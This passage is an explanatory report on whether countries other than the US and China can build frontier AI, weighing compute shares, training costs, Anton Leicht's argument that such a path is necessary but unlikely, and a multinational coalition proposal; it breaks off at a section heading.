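# Whether a Non-American Path to Advanced AI Is Feasible, and the Argument That It Is Both Necessary and Out of Reach

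## Who builds advanced AI, and what a non-American path would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models can write software, work through mathematics, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. At the end of 2026, American companies build the strongest ones. Chinese companies are some months behind, and no developer in any other country has reached the same level. A non-American path to advanced AI would give other countries such systems without making them depend on a few American firms and the government that regulates them. The issue became urgent for many governments in June 2026, when the United States cut off foreign access to a leading model.

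The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, also run very large laboratories. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Much of what outsiders know about their relative strength comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in the field. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that combines the results of many tests. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

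"Frontier" is a relative term, so the standard rises as models improve, but lawmakers need a more fixed one. A 2025 California law calls a model "frontier" if its developer used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses that threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Based on published estimates, it places both Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada below the threshold as of July 2026. But as computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross it while still trailing the best by a wide margin. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo that argues for a joint project, sets a harder test, requiring a "frontier AI state" to be able to develop, deploy and keep advancing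 such models by itself.

### What goes into a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model does well on a huge body of text and other material. Training takes many specialised chips. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing power. The H100 is a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of that total, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it.

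The chips need electricity, and the largest users now need gigawatts of it. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to company disclosures cited in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2025 figure would supply roughly 1.5 million American homes. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* adds up the known AI data centres in Europe and projects that they will reach around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about as much as this one American company was using a year earlier.

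Bulk data is less of a barrier than it may seem. Abecassis and colleagues point out that most training data is public. The expensive data is what experts write, label or correct for training, and companies generally keep it to themselves.

Skilled people are harder to count. Abecassis and colleagues think that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. They also find that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from or work in countries other than the US and China. That figure is generous because it includes people who grew up in Europe or India and now work in California. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) counts researchers by where they work, and puts the EU's share of top-tier AI researchers at a fifth of the American share.

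The newest ingredient is AI itself. Coding agents, systems that write and run software on their own, now do much of the work inside AI laboratories, including work on the next model. How much this speeds up development is still unsettled. Bogaart and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, but add that this is one data point. Newcomers are at a disadvantage because an established laboratory uses its own best model, sometimes before anyone outside can, while a newcomer has to rent one from a competitor or make do with a weaker one.

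### Training, experiments and serving

AI companies use computing power, or compute, for three things, and a country may need it for one without the others. Training produces the model's weights. Its cost doesn't depend on how many people will later use the model, so a country of five million would pay as much as a country of three hundred million. Staff run research experiments to find out what is worth putting into a full-scale training run, and many of these experiments lead nowhere. Serving, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model for its users, and its cost rises with every user and task.

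Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving models and research of all kinds in 2025, and that research took a larger share in 2024. Within research, experiments used more compute in 2024 than final training runs did. The price of a final run therefore covers less than half of the compute a frontier developer pays for, and would understate what a new developer needs. A government that only wants to run a model someone else has trained needs compute just for serving.

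### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The method uses customs records, which works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan before shipping them. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release, adds that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of computing power is much lower because its chips are weaker.

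The tracker from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute gives a finer breakdown for the countries that might form a coalition, and its American and Chinese figures match Epoch's. The table shows the tracker's figures beside the shares that Abecassis and colleagues gave a year earlier.

| | Share of world AI compute, memo of November 2025 | Share of world AI compute, tracker of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
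| United States | about 75% | 72% |
| China | 15% | 9.9% |
| European Union | 5% | 5.1% |
| Japan | not given | 1.6% |
| United Kingdom | not given | 1.2% |
| South Korea | not given | 0.4% |

China's 15% and 10% shares come from different Epoch datasets, so the fall does not mean that China lost a third of its share in a year. The older shares, which Epoch AI dates to May 2025, come from a list of known large clusters (groups of chips wired together to work as one machine). Abecassis and colleagues used an October 2025 version of the same list for the counts that advocates of a coalition often start from: 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 states together.

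Those counts are far below the true totals. In March 2025 the list covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the list had for the entire United States two months earlier. Coverage is worst for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same kind of data, warn that the Chinese figures should be treated as lower bounds because few systems there can be verified. The ratio between the American clusters and those of the other G7 states, nearly fourteen to one, is more informative than either number, though it also depends on who publishes what.

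Customs records catch much more, but they miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, so any total for China is uncertain. Both datasets also record where chips are, while the memo refers to compute that the United States "controls". An American company's data centre in Ireland therefore counts as European, and chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia do not count towards China's share.

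Epoch AI found that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies like these. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute is used by other businesses for other purposes, not by the top laboratories. The EU, Japan, Britain and South Korea together have 8.3% of the world's AI compute, not far below China's 9.9%, but those chips already have owners and customers. A coalition of these possible partners would have to buy out the owners, outbid the customers or build new capacity.

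### Four things the phrase can mean

China's is the one non-American path that already exists. Chinese companies train models that trail the American ones by months, and their government wants independence from American technology. But this path isn't fully separate from the American one, because smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute by Epoch AI's median estimate. A third country that adopted Chinese models would also still depend on a foreign supplier.

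A country can also try alone, usually by backing a home company as a "national champion", such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. Abecassis and colleagues consider this expensive for each country and wasteful overall, because every government pays for its own copy of the same infrastructure.

In a coalition project, several countries would jointly build and own a frontier system. They would share the fixed cost of training, and each would pay to run the system for its own population. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes this kind of project, and most of the dispute about feasibility concerns it.

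Another hope is a different technical approach that needs less compute. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches the much larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. But Grok 4 dates from 2025 and is no longer at the frontier, and the match covers only some benchmarks. OLMo is also an American model. Any laboratory that learns of a compute-saving method can use it, and one with twenty times the chips can apply it at twenty times the scale. To close the gap, a newcomer would need an approach that gains little from extra compute, or one that the leaders fail to copy for some years. Abecassis and colleagues want their coalition to gamble on some approaches of this kind, so the technical and political routes can be pursued together.

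### Middle powers

In the AI debate, "middle powers" usually means the advanced economies other than the United States and China, such as the EU states, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Schwab and colleagues note that international relations scholars have never agreed on a definition, and their own does not require wealth. It covers any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some say over how companies deploy frontier models, which brings in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. That definition suits a study of regulation, but money and engineers matter more for building a frontier system. Abecassis and colleagues therefore use the term "bridge powers" for countries with real strength in AI research, data and computing but without the scale to sustain a frontier programme alone.

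### How much control "sovereign AI" requires

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run or control without another state's permission. Governments use the phrase for very different ambitions.

The most demanding version is to own every layer of the supply chain, from raw materials and chip factories up to the model. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide that chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, which is more than any country can easily hold. By this standard even the United States has no sovereign AI, because it relies on TSMC's factories. It is also unclear what holding an element means. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine positions in the chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and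 Turobov stress that neither hosting a company's headquarters nor hosting the activity is enough by itself to give the government control.

A more modest aim is to own the model and the data centres but buy the chips abroad. Abecassis and colleagues take this position, and acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to hardware sold largely by American companies. Washington could still cut off new chips, though those already installed would keep working.

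Below that, the difference between closed and open-weight models becomes decisive. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers use the model over the internet for as long as the owner and its government allow. The leading American models are closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Once a country has a copy on its own machines, no one can take it back, though the licence may still restrict how it is used (Meta's Llama licence, for instance, excludes most military uses). But the developer may keep its next model closed, so a country that relies on open weights has no guarantee of getting later models.

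In the least demanding sense, a non-American path means being able to switch suppliers. A government that takes this view accepts foreign services as long as it can move its work elsewhere when one of them fails or changes its terms. This costs little and protects well against a supplier going bankrupt or raising prices. It protects much less against an export ban, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all subject to the US government.

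## The argument that a non-American path is necessary and out of reach

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank. Within a week Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had published an essay on what the order meant for everyone else. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that middle powers may need a frontier system of their own, describes what building one would take, and predicts that they won't do it. The argument has six steps:

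1. The best AI systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. The US government controls access to those systems, and no ally can bind it.
3. A country without its own system is therefore at the mercy of those who have one, so it needs its own.
4. A system below the frontier does not meet that need.
5. Reaching the frontier takes a coalition of countries, about $500 billion over four years, some three million American chips, and protection from American pressure while the work goes on.
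6. Governments will not do this.

In February, Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argued that middle powers would waste time and money building their own frontier models and should import American ones under long-term agreements. In May, his *Cut Off* still maintained that they could not solve the problem by building their own, but added that they would have to keep some ability to do so in case everything else failed. In June he wrote that sceptics like himself had dismissed the idea too readily.

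### A plan or a reductio

Leicht offers *The Moonshot* both to readers who will take it as a plan to send to a minister and to readers who will take it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a position by following it to a conclusion nobody will accept. For the second group, the $500 billion shows that people who call for AI sovereignty don't mean it.

Readers did interpret the argument in these different ways. Reed (2026), who interviewed Leicht on 19 June for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introduces him as someone who thinks middle powers should band together and build their own models. The blogger guywj, replying in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing. In the full 80,000 Hours transcript, Leicht himself says that he is not yet convinced the project is the right thing to do and that he expects it won't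 happen.

He recommends managed dependence instead. Middle powers would accept that they are behind, sign access deals, attract American investment and tie their industries closely to American model providers. In his preferred deal, a country helps an American laboratory build a data centre of about a gigawatt within one to two years, and the laboratory promises to sell in that country whatever it sells in the United States. If Washington later tries to restrict exports, the laboratory has a reason to lobby against the restrictions because it has billions invested abroad.

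Leicht also thinks that a failed bid for independence would do lasting damage. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he argues that a government that backs a weak domestic model will be tempted to make its own firms use it. Those firms would then become less competitive and need protection too, so the barriers would spread. He acknowledges, though, that dependence is uncomfortable. *The Moonshot* ends with Europeans checking their phones each morning to see whether they still have access to the leading models.

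### What a lead of a few months is worth

In the first step of the argument, Leicht expects countries without frontier AI to keep growing, but more slowly than the countries that own the best systems. Reed asked why that would be a catastrophe, since the United States already outmatches most countries in most things and Europeans would be able to buy better and cheaper American products. Leicht agreed that the economic effects might be mild, but he fears a loss of bargaining power. Once one state can cut another off with little harm to itself, the weaker state can hardly refuse a request from the stronger one for a military base or a natural resource.

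In this argument, a non-American path is therefore necessary for independence. A government that cares mainly about living standards has much less reason to accept the argument.

Leicht gives two ways a lead of a few months could grow into that kind of gap. Some activities are direct contests, such as cyberattack and defence or financial trading, so how good an AI needs to be depends on how good the rival's is. In other fields an early advantage might compound, because a firm with better AI designs a better product, learns from making it, and starts the next one ahead of its competitors.

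Leicht concedes that the second effect is weak for now. If a new material takes 24 months to reach the production line, discovering it three months sooner changes little. The effect would grow as companies shortened that cycle by automating their laboratories and factories, so the first step of the argument is partly a forecast of how fast the rest of the economy will automate. The American firms that got early access to Mythos had reportedly used it only to strengthen their defences, though Leicht also mentions press reports that the National Security Agency might be using it for attack.

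Step 4 depends on the same forecast. If a few months are decisive, a home-built model that trails by a few months leaves a country exposed. Leicht adds that if Washington restricts access to frontier models, followers can no longer see or copy them, and if it doesn't, importing is cheaper than building. This overlooks a country that loses all its American services at once and needs even a mediocre model to keep its ministries and firms running. A domestic model can be worth paying for as a backup, even if it doesn't protect the country against rivals with better ones. In February Leicht himself suggested keeping a developer such as Mistral as a joint European fallback in case American services were cut off.

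### How firmly Washington controls access

Leicht's case for the second step rests on how the June order came about. He writes that American officials were worried about domestic cybersecurity and chose export controls because these were the strongest tool they could use at short notice. In his account, the harm to foreign users was a side effect. He describes an executive branch that acts on personal loyalty and short-term considerations, and a Congress too divided to restrain it.

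*Cut Off*, written before the order, gave slower-moving reasons to expect restrictions. Developers and governments fear misuse and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Computing power is scarce, and every additional user of a frontier model needs some, so an AI company gains less from a new foreign market than a seller of ordinary software would. Once the US government has formal control over who gets a model, it can use that control in disputes over trade or food standards.

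But the administration later lifted both the order against Anthropic and a similar restriction on OpenAI, as Winter-Levy (2026) and two other Carnegie researchers note in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. There is also a commercial reason to doubt that a permanent lockout would hold. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, points out that investors in America's data centres are counting on a worldwide market; a hundred approved companies would be too few customers to justify building a $100 billion data centre.

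Leicht himself called the Fable case a "red herring" in the interview. At that point, he said, no market had access to Fable, including the American one, so the order had not put foreign firms at a disadvantage to American ones. This makes the episode weaker evidence for the growing gap in step 1, which would arise if Washington let American firms use the best models while denying them to allies. The episode still shows that Washington will disregard its allies' interests, which is enough to make American AI an unreliable supply.

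### From needing access to needing ownership

Even if both premises hold, it doesn't follow that a country has to own a frontier system, because it might find another source of leverage over the states that do. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe four scenarios, defined by the speed of AI progress and the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Leicht's premises match their "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the gap is large. Even there, they think some middle powers may do best by holding a position in the supply chain that the United States cannot do without.

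An essay from the research group Forethought makes a more unusual proposal, in which middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances. They would then use it to make sure that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, refuses to help the United States or China crush them. But the plan requires the stronger state to accept a limit on its own system, so it would work only for countries that still have enough leverage to insist on one.

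In the interview, Leicht narrowed the claim. He said a country can probably end up fine by combining several bets: that American policy will settle down, that competition will make good models cheap, that followers will keep up, or that most of the profit will go to whoever uses AI well. Only a country that wants to be certain of its safety has to build advanced AI, he said. The path is therefore necessary only for certainty, which governments rarely seek against any threat.

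The project would not provide it either. For four years the coalition would depend on American chips, and at first on American coding agents as well. It would protect its chip supply by threatening to withhold goods that American chipmakers need, a tactic Leicht calls "a highly risky bet". The project is one very expensive bet, and the alternative is to make several cheaper ones.

A simple inequality shows what a government would have to believe to prefer the expensive one. Let *p* be the probability that the world of steps 1 and 2 arrives, *q* the probability that the project reaches the frontier in that world, *L* the loss that success would then prevent, and *C* the cost. A government that weighs gains and losses evenly should build if

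*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

If *C* is $500 billion and, for illustration, *p* is one in five and *q* is one in four, the loss prevented would have to exceed $10 trillion. A government that fears losing its independence more than it minds the expense would accept worse odds. The true cost could also be lower, since coalition members would own shares in a valuable company if the project worked.

### Unable or unwilling

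In *Import Imperatives* Leicht wrote that every country other than the United States and China was already outmatched in capital, energy, chips and talent. In *The Moonshot* he grants that determined states plausibly have enough energy, talent and money, and perhaps even semiconductors. In February he had also seen little reason to think a government-backed effort would do better, since even the most ambitious plans aimed only for the capacity America had a year earlier. In *The Moonshot* he supposes a far larger effort, with a whole coalition fully committed.

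So when he calls the path "out of reach", he means that governments won't take it. He told Reed that Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could together afford $500 billion, and that Germany alone has taken on special debt packages of a similar kind. But he doubts that any finance ministry would agree to pay its share, because the project has no clear customers and could provoke both American retaliation and hostile voters at home. States buy warplanes and aircraft carriers without expecting a profit, but they do so to counter threats they already believe in.

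Not everyone agrees that Leicht's project would have the resources it needs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) projects that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and concludes that no coalition can match this dollar for dollar. Leicht's budget is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of that. He replies that the comparison is misleading because those companies are buying computing power to serve billions of customers, while his project would at first have almost no customers.

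Unwillingness is also a different kind of obstacle for a coalition than for a single member. A coalition as a whole cannot cite its own reluctance as proof that the project is impossible, but the reluctance of the others constrains a single member as much as a shortage of chips would. Canada cannot build a frontier system merely because Europe could afford one. Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first because each still hopes for a good arrangement of its own with Washington. Step 6 is a sound prediction about each government separately, and it can come true even if all of them would prefer the project to succeed.

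The prediction may also be partly self-fulfilling. The project needs researchers to leave well-paid jobs at American laboratories, and few will leave for a venture that everyone expects to collapse.

### Why need and difficulty rise together

A government that keeps a model from foreigners because the model is dangerous has the same reason to stop them from building an equally dangerous one outside its control. Leicht thinks Washington is very unlikely to restrict American models while still supplying chips to a project whose declared aim is to match them. Chips are also easy to control, because the legal powers exist, one American firm dominates the supply, and there are enough American buyers to take the chips foreigners don't get.

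Leicht doubts that Washington's reluctance to cut off chip sales to China should give allies hope. American officials worry that a cutoff would lead China to build up its own chip industry, whereas Europe would simply go without, so an ally could end up with worse access than a rival.

Coding agents raise the same difficulty. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier models, and Leicht expects competitors may do the same. A new laboratory without access to these models could start with Chinese open-weight agents, but he thinks that would make it harder to reach the frontier.

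This affects *q* in the inequality. The project is valuable in the case where Washington withholds its best models, so *q* should be the chance of success in that case, when chips and agents are hardest to get. An estimate based on today's market would be too optimistic.

Leicht sees some room for manoeuvre. Nvidia wants more customers and has influence in Washington. American officials might not take the project seriously until it had its chips, when it might be too late to stop it. Coalition countries would use their supplies of chipmaking equipment and materials as the deterrent.

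That deterrent is hard to reconcile with the second step. If no economic incentive can bind Washington, a threat to its chip industry won't keep chips available. If such threats do work, a coalition could use them to secure access to the models and save the $500 billion. Leicht answers that selling chips is a much smaller concession than sharing the most powerful models, and that a threat aimed at Nvidia would lead the company to advocate for the project. This may be right, but the case for building then depends on a narrow range of American behaviour, in which Washington yields on chips but not on models.

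### The price of waiting

Leicht told Reed that each six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. A coalition that spent half a year getting its budget approved would then need $600 billion, and by the time it had raised that, the cost might be near $1 trillion. Chips would be harder to buy, American laboratories would be further ahead and less willing to rent out their agents, and Washington would be more alert to the threat. By this estimate, the cost had risen to about $600 billion by the end of 2026.

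He offers the figure as a guess, without a calculation, and warns in *The Moonshot* that even his original estimates might be off by a lot. The direction is more credible than the amount. Brookings also finds that the gap in scale is widening quickly. A newcomer can learn the leading laboratories' methods by hiring their staff, but that opportunity is closing too, because those laboratories increasingly keep their teams apart and each recruit will know less.

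Evidence that a country needs its own system comes late. Leicht thinks deploying a frontier model would take about two years from the launch of a project if all goes well, so governments would have to recognise the need at least two years in advance, but he expects political awareness to lag behind events.

He would change his mind and back the project if governments really wanted it and if access deals had failed, for instance because Washington had blocked them or restricted chips even for data centres in allied countries. But a restriction on chips for allies would also stop the project from getting its hardware, so it would be nearly impossible to start just when the case for starting was clearest.

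Building is therefore cheapest while American chips are still on sale and the danger is still in doubt, but that is also when a finance minister is least likely to agree to it. Winter-Levy and colleagues warn that countries that wait for full clarity may act too late, and point out that Taiwan had to invest in semiconductors in the early 1980s to hold its present position. They advise countries to prefer measures that would be useful in several possible futures, above all control over some part of the supply chain. A frontier project does badly by that standard, since Leicht himself says it is worthless as a response to the threat if it falls short of the frontier.

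### Three ways to respond

Anyone who finds a goal both necessary and impossible can lower the aim, widen what is possible or reject a premise.

Managed dependence aims for a tolerable risk rather than certainty. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* also aims lower, proposing that a coalition pool money and talent in a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive so that no supplier could dictate terms. Brookings would concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost. These plans are affordable, but they require step 4 to be false, at least for the uses they cover. Leicht also objects on political grounds that a government with a modest AI programme can tell itself for years that it is dealing with the problem.

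guywj tries to widen what is possible by changing the order of events. Middle powers would first form a coalition to bargain for access, pooling the parts of the supply chain that each controls. If that failed, the same alliance could go on to build. The politics are as hard as in Leicht's plan, since Washington could pick off members one by one, but governments would find out whether they can hold together before they had spent $500 billion. The drawback is time. By Leicht's estimate a year of bargaining would add $200 billion or more to the price of building, and a threat that had already failed to secure models would be less convincing when the coalition needed chips.

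Leicht has since developed his fallback into a proposal to link Europe's industrial strengths with American models. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks this proposal as a recipe for further capture by American companies. A month later, Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objected less to the belief that Europe must have the latest models than to the premise that it should make almost any concession to get them. That objection counts against the fallback as much as the project, because energy subsidies and easier permits for American data centres are concessions too. The strength of this objection depends on how much a country loses by using models a few months old. The June order showed how quickly access can disappear, but it didn't last long enough to provide much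 evidence of that loss.

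## The case that a coalition could build frontier AI

On 24 November 2025, half a year before the June order, Abecassis and colleagues warned in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the United States could cut other countries off from its best models. The 29 authors are researchers and policy specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. They argue that a partnership of middle powers can build frontier models, and that these countries need such a partnership to protect their sovereignty, economies and security. Most of their memo is about whether the resources exist. They leave open whether governments will act, which is the step Leicht expects to fail.

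### Dependency or weakness

In their account, a country without frontier models must choose between what they call dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, it becomes dependent on a supplying country that can cut off the service, hold back the strongest capabilities, copy sensitive data or demand worse terms of trade. If it limits its use of foreign AI, it becomes weaker as it falls behind in productivity, science and defence. Dependency carries an extra risk in public services such as tax collection, because citizens cannot opt out of them the way a company can change supplier.

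Abecassis and colleagues then compare four ways of getting access to frontier AI:

| Strategy | Does it reach the frontier? | Does it protect sovereignty? | Is it affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Nearly: several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | No | Yes, at first, but the dependence continues |
| Adopt open models | No: more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
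| Back national champions | No: each country works separately | Partly, and the firms may need foreign owners | No: every country pays for the same infrastructure |
| Form a partnership | Achievable | Yes, through joint control and guaranteed access | Yes, because members share the cost |

The partnership comes out best partly because the first three rows describe what countries have got from these strategies, while the last describes what Abecassis and colleagues expect. They adapted the table from *Airbus for AI*, a policy brief by Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025). The original has a separate row for joint research projects, including proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Tan and colleagues rate these as uncompetitive because they have the wrong incentives for making a product and little access to capital. Abecassis and colleagues leave that row out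 and cite CERN as a precedent. Their partnership would have to be organised quite differently from most publicly funded research to be competitive by Tan and colleagues' criteria.

They also reject the cheaper option of following a few months behind. They expect security agencies to press developers not to release open-weight models once these become dangerous enough. Leading companies would meanwhile earn the money for their next models, while businesses in the follower countries worked with weaker tools. They add that AI tends towards natural monopoly, since a model is very expensive to develop and cheap to serve to each additional customer. But that would make entry hard for any latecomer, including a coalition.

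### Sharing the cost of training

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the memo on the OECD's AI website, compares training a model to writing a book and serving it to printing copies. Writing the book takes the same effort however many people read it. If ten countries split a $6.6 billion training run equally, each would pay $660 million. Pooling saves much less on serving, and countries may prefer to serve the model at home, where they can protect sensitive uses.

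The same reasoning applies to research experiments, which can use more compute than the final training run. A coalition could therefore share much more than the cost of one run, but its total costs would also be much higher.

For computing power, Abecassis and colleagues point to Europe's public supercomputers, such as Germany's Jupiter with 24,000 chips, and to five planned "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. They think this capacity, together with what other coalition members have or could soon build, would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up would take much more investment. Even if each gigafactory chip were worth two H100s, the five sites together would have about a million H100-equivalents, fewer than the 1.1 million that a single site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had in August 2026.

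The European chips would also sit in different countries. Engineers can spread a training run over several sites, and France's national computing agency is working with the University of Bristol on methods that let each country keep its data at home. That collaboration is evidence that governments will try distributed training, but not that it works for a frontier model. Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrated computing will keep some advantage.

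The pooling of resources is still modest. In February 2026, the European Commission opened a competition that will fund a single project to train a frontier model, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body. The German and French research institutes DFKI and Inria also agreed to set up a joint AI centre. A DFKI spokesman told the broadcaster DW that the centre would begin work by the fourth quarter of the year.

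### The cost projections against what happened

Abecassis and colleagues projected the cost of the leading training run and the leading compute cluster, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Compute cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Both rows extend past trends. The first starts from an estimated $480 million for Grok 4, which covers hardware and electricity but not salaries, and multiplies it by 2.4 each year. The second starts from $3 billion for the hardware behind Grok 3 and multiplies it by 1.9 each year. The factor of 2.4 comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which measured the growth in costs since 2016 and gave a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Over three years, growth at the lower end of that interval would bring the cost of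 the 2028 run to $3.8 billion, and growth at the upper end would bring it to $14 billion.

The cluster projection has turned out far too low. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives a capital cost of $39.3 billion for an Indiana data centre that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, and its *Colossus 2* gives $35.8 billion for the SpaceXAI site. These totals include land and buildings, which the memo's figures leave out. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, hardware makes up $30 billion of the typical $44 billion per gigawatt. At that ratio, New Carlisle has about $27 billion of hardware and Colossus 2 about $24 billion. Both amounts are more than four times the projection for 2026 and already exceed the projection for 2028.

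The comparison isn't exact. Several companies use Colossus 2, and a data centre of this size can run many jobs at once, so its whole cost shouldn't count towards one developer's training. Amazon also designs the chips at New Carlisle, so hardware may account for a different share of the cost there. The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, while another Epoch AI page gives 1,246. But Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and an error of that size would not close a fourfold gap.

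Part of the problem was that the memo started from too low a figure. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a cost of $12.9 billion for SpaceXAI's older Memphis site. Nearly $9 billion of that is hardware, three times the memo's figure for 2025. The site had reached roughly its present size in July 2025, four months before the memo came out. Growth was also faster than the memo assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than a threefold increase each year. Cost rises more slowly than capacity because newer chips do more work per dollar, but evidently faster than 1.9-fold a year.

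The training-run projection is harder to check because companies rarely publish what they spend. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's run cost $40 million, so the record would be around $400 million, close to the memo's figure for Grok 4 but well below its $1.1 billion projection for 2026. But the data cover only some models and may omit the newest American ones. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that the all-in cost of a new frontier model reaches into the billions. Both statements could be true, because an all-in figure can include experiments and salaries. The memo's figure excludes salaries, which is a large omission, since Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for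 29–49% of the development cost of the models it examined.

A group of rich countries could still afford a training run that costs one or two billion dollars. The hardware is a larger problem. Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion of EU commitments as the foundation of their project, which is roughly the price of the hardware at one American site. They also cite expected spending of over $300 billion by American companies in 2025, less than half of what Brookings expects from five of them in 2026. They said that matching such spending was neither feasible nor necessary, but they underestimated how much a partnership would need even for a much smaller effort.

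### Researchers and data

The figure of 87 researchers out of 100 comes from a list of the most-cited people who give "machine learning" as a field on Google Scholar. It includes everyone who comes from or works in a country other than the United States and China. The other 13 must therefore come from one of those two countries and work in the same one or the other.

The 87 include people now employed in America, so the figure is a poor guide to how many already work in a possible member country. The OECD.AI summary goes further and states that countries outside the US and China "possess" a majority of the world's top researchers, which does not follow. The count would also include researchers from Russia or Iran, which are not likely partners.

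Citations are also an imperfect guide to who can build a frontier model. They accumulate over a career and favour people who publish, but the memo notes that leading laboratories keep their crucial methods as trade secrets. The engineers who know how to keep a training run on hundreds of thousands of chips from failing may have few citations.

Abecassis and colleagues think many of these people would come home for good salaries, enough computing power and a project with public aims. By January 2026, 30 top researchers had backed a European laboratory planned by France, Germany and the European Commission, according to *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026). This suggests some interest, though endorsing a laboratory is much easier than leaving a job for it.

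A coalition would help with data mainly by letting members share the fixed cost of cleaning it and paying experts to label it. Companies might also contribute private records in exchange for preferential access to the model. Industrial or medical records that no American laboratory has could give the model an advantage in those fields, though it is less clear that they would improve its general abilities.

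### Who would use the model

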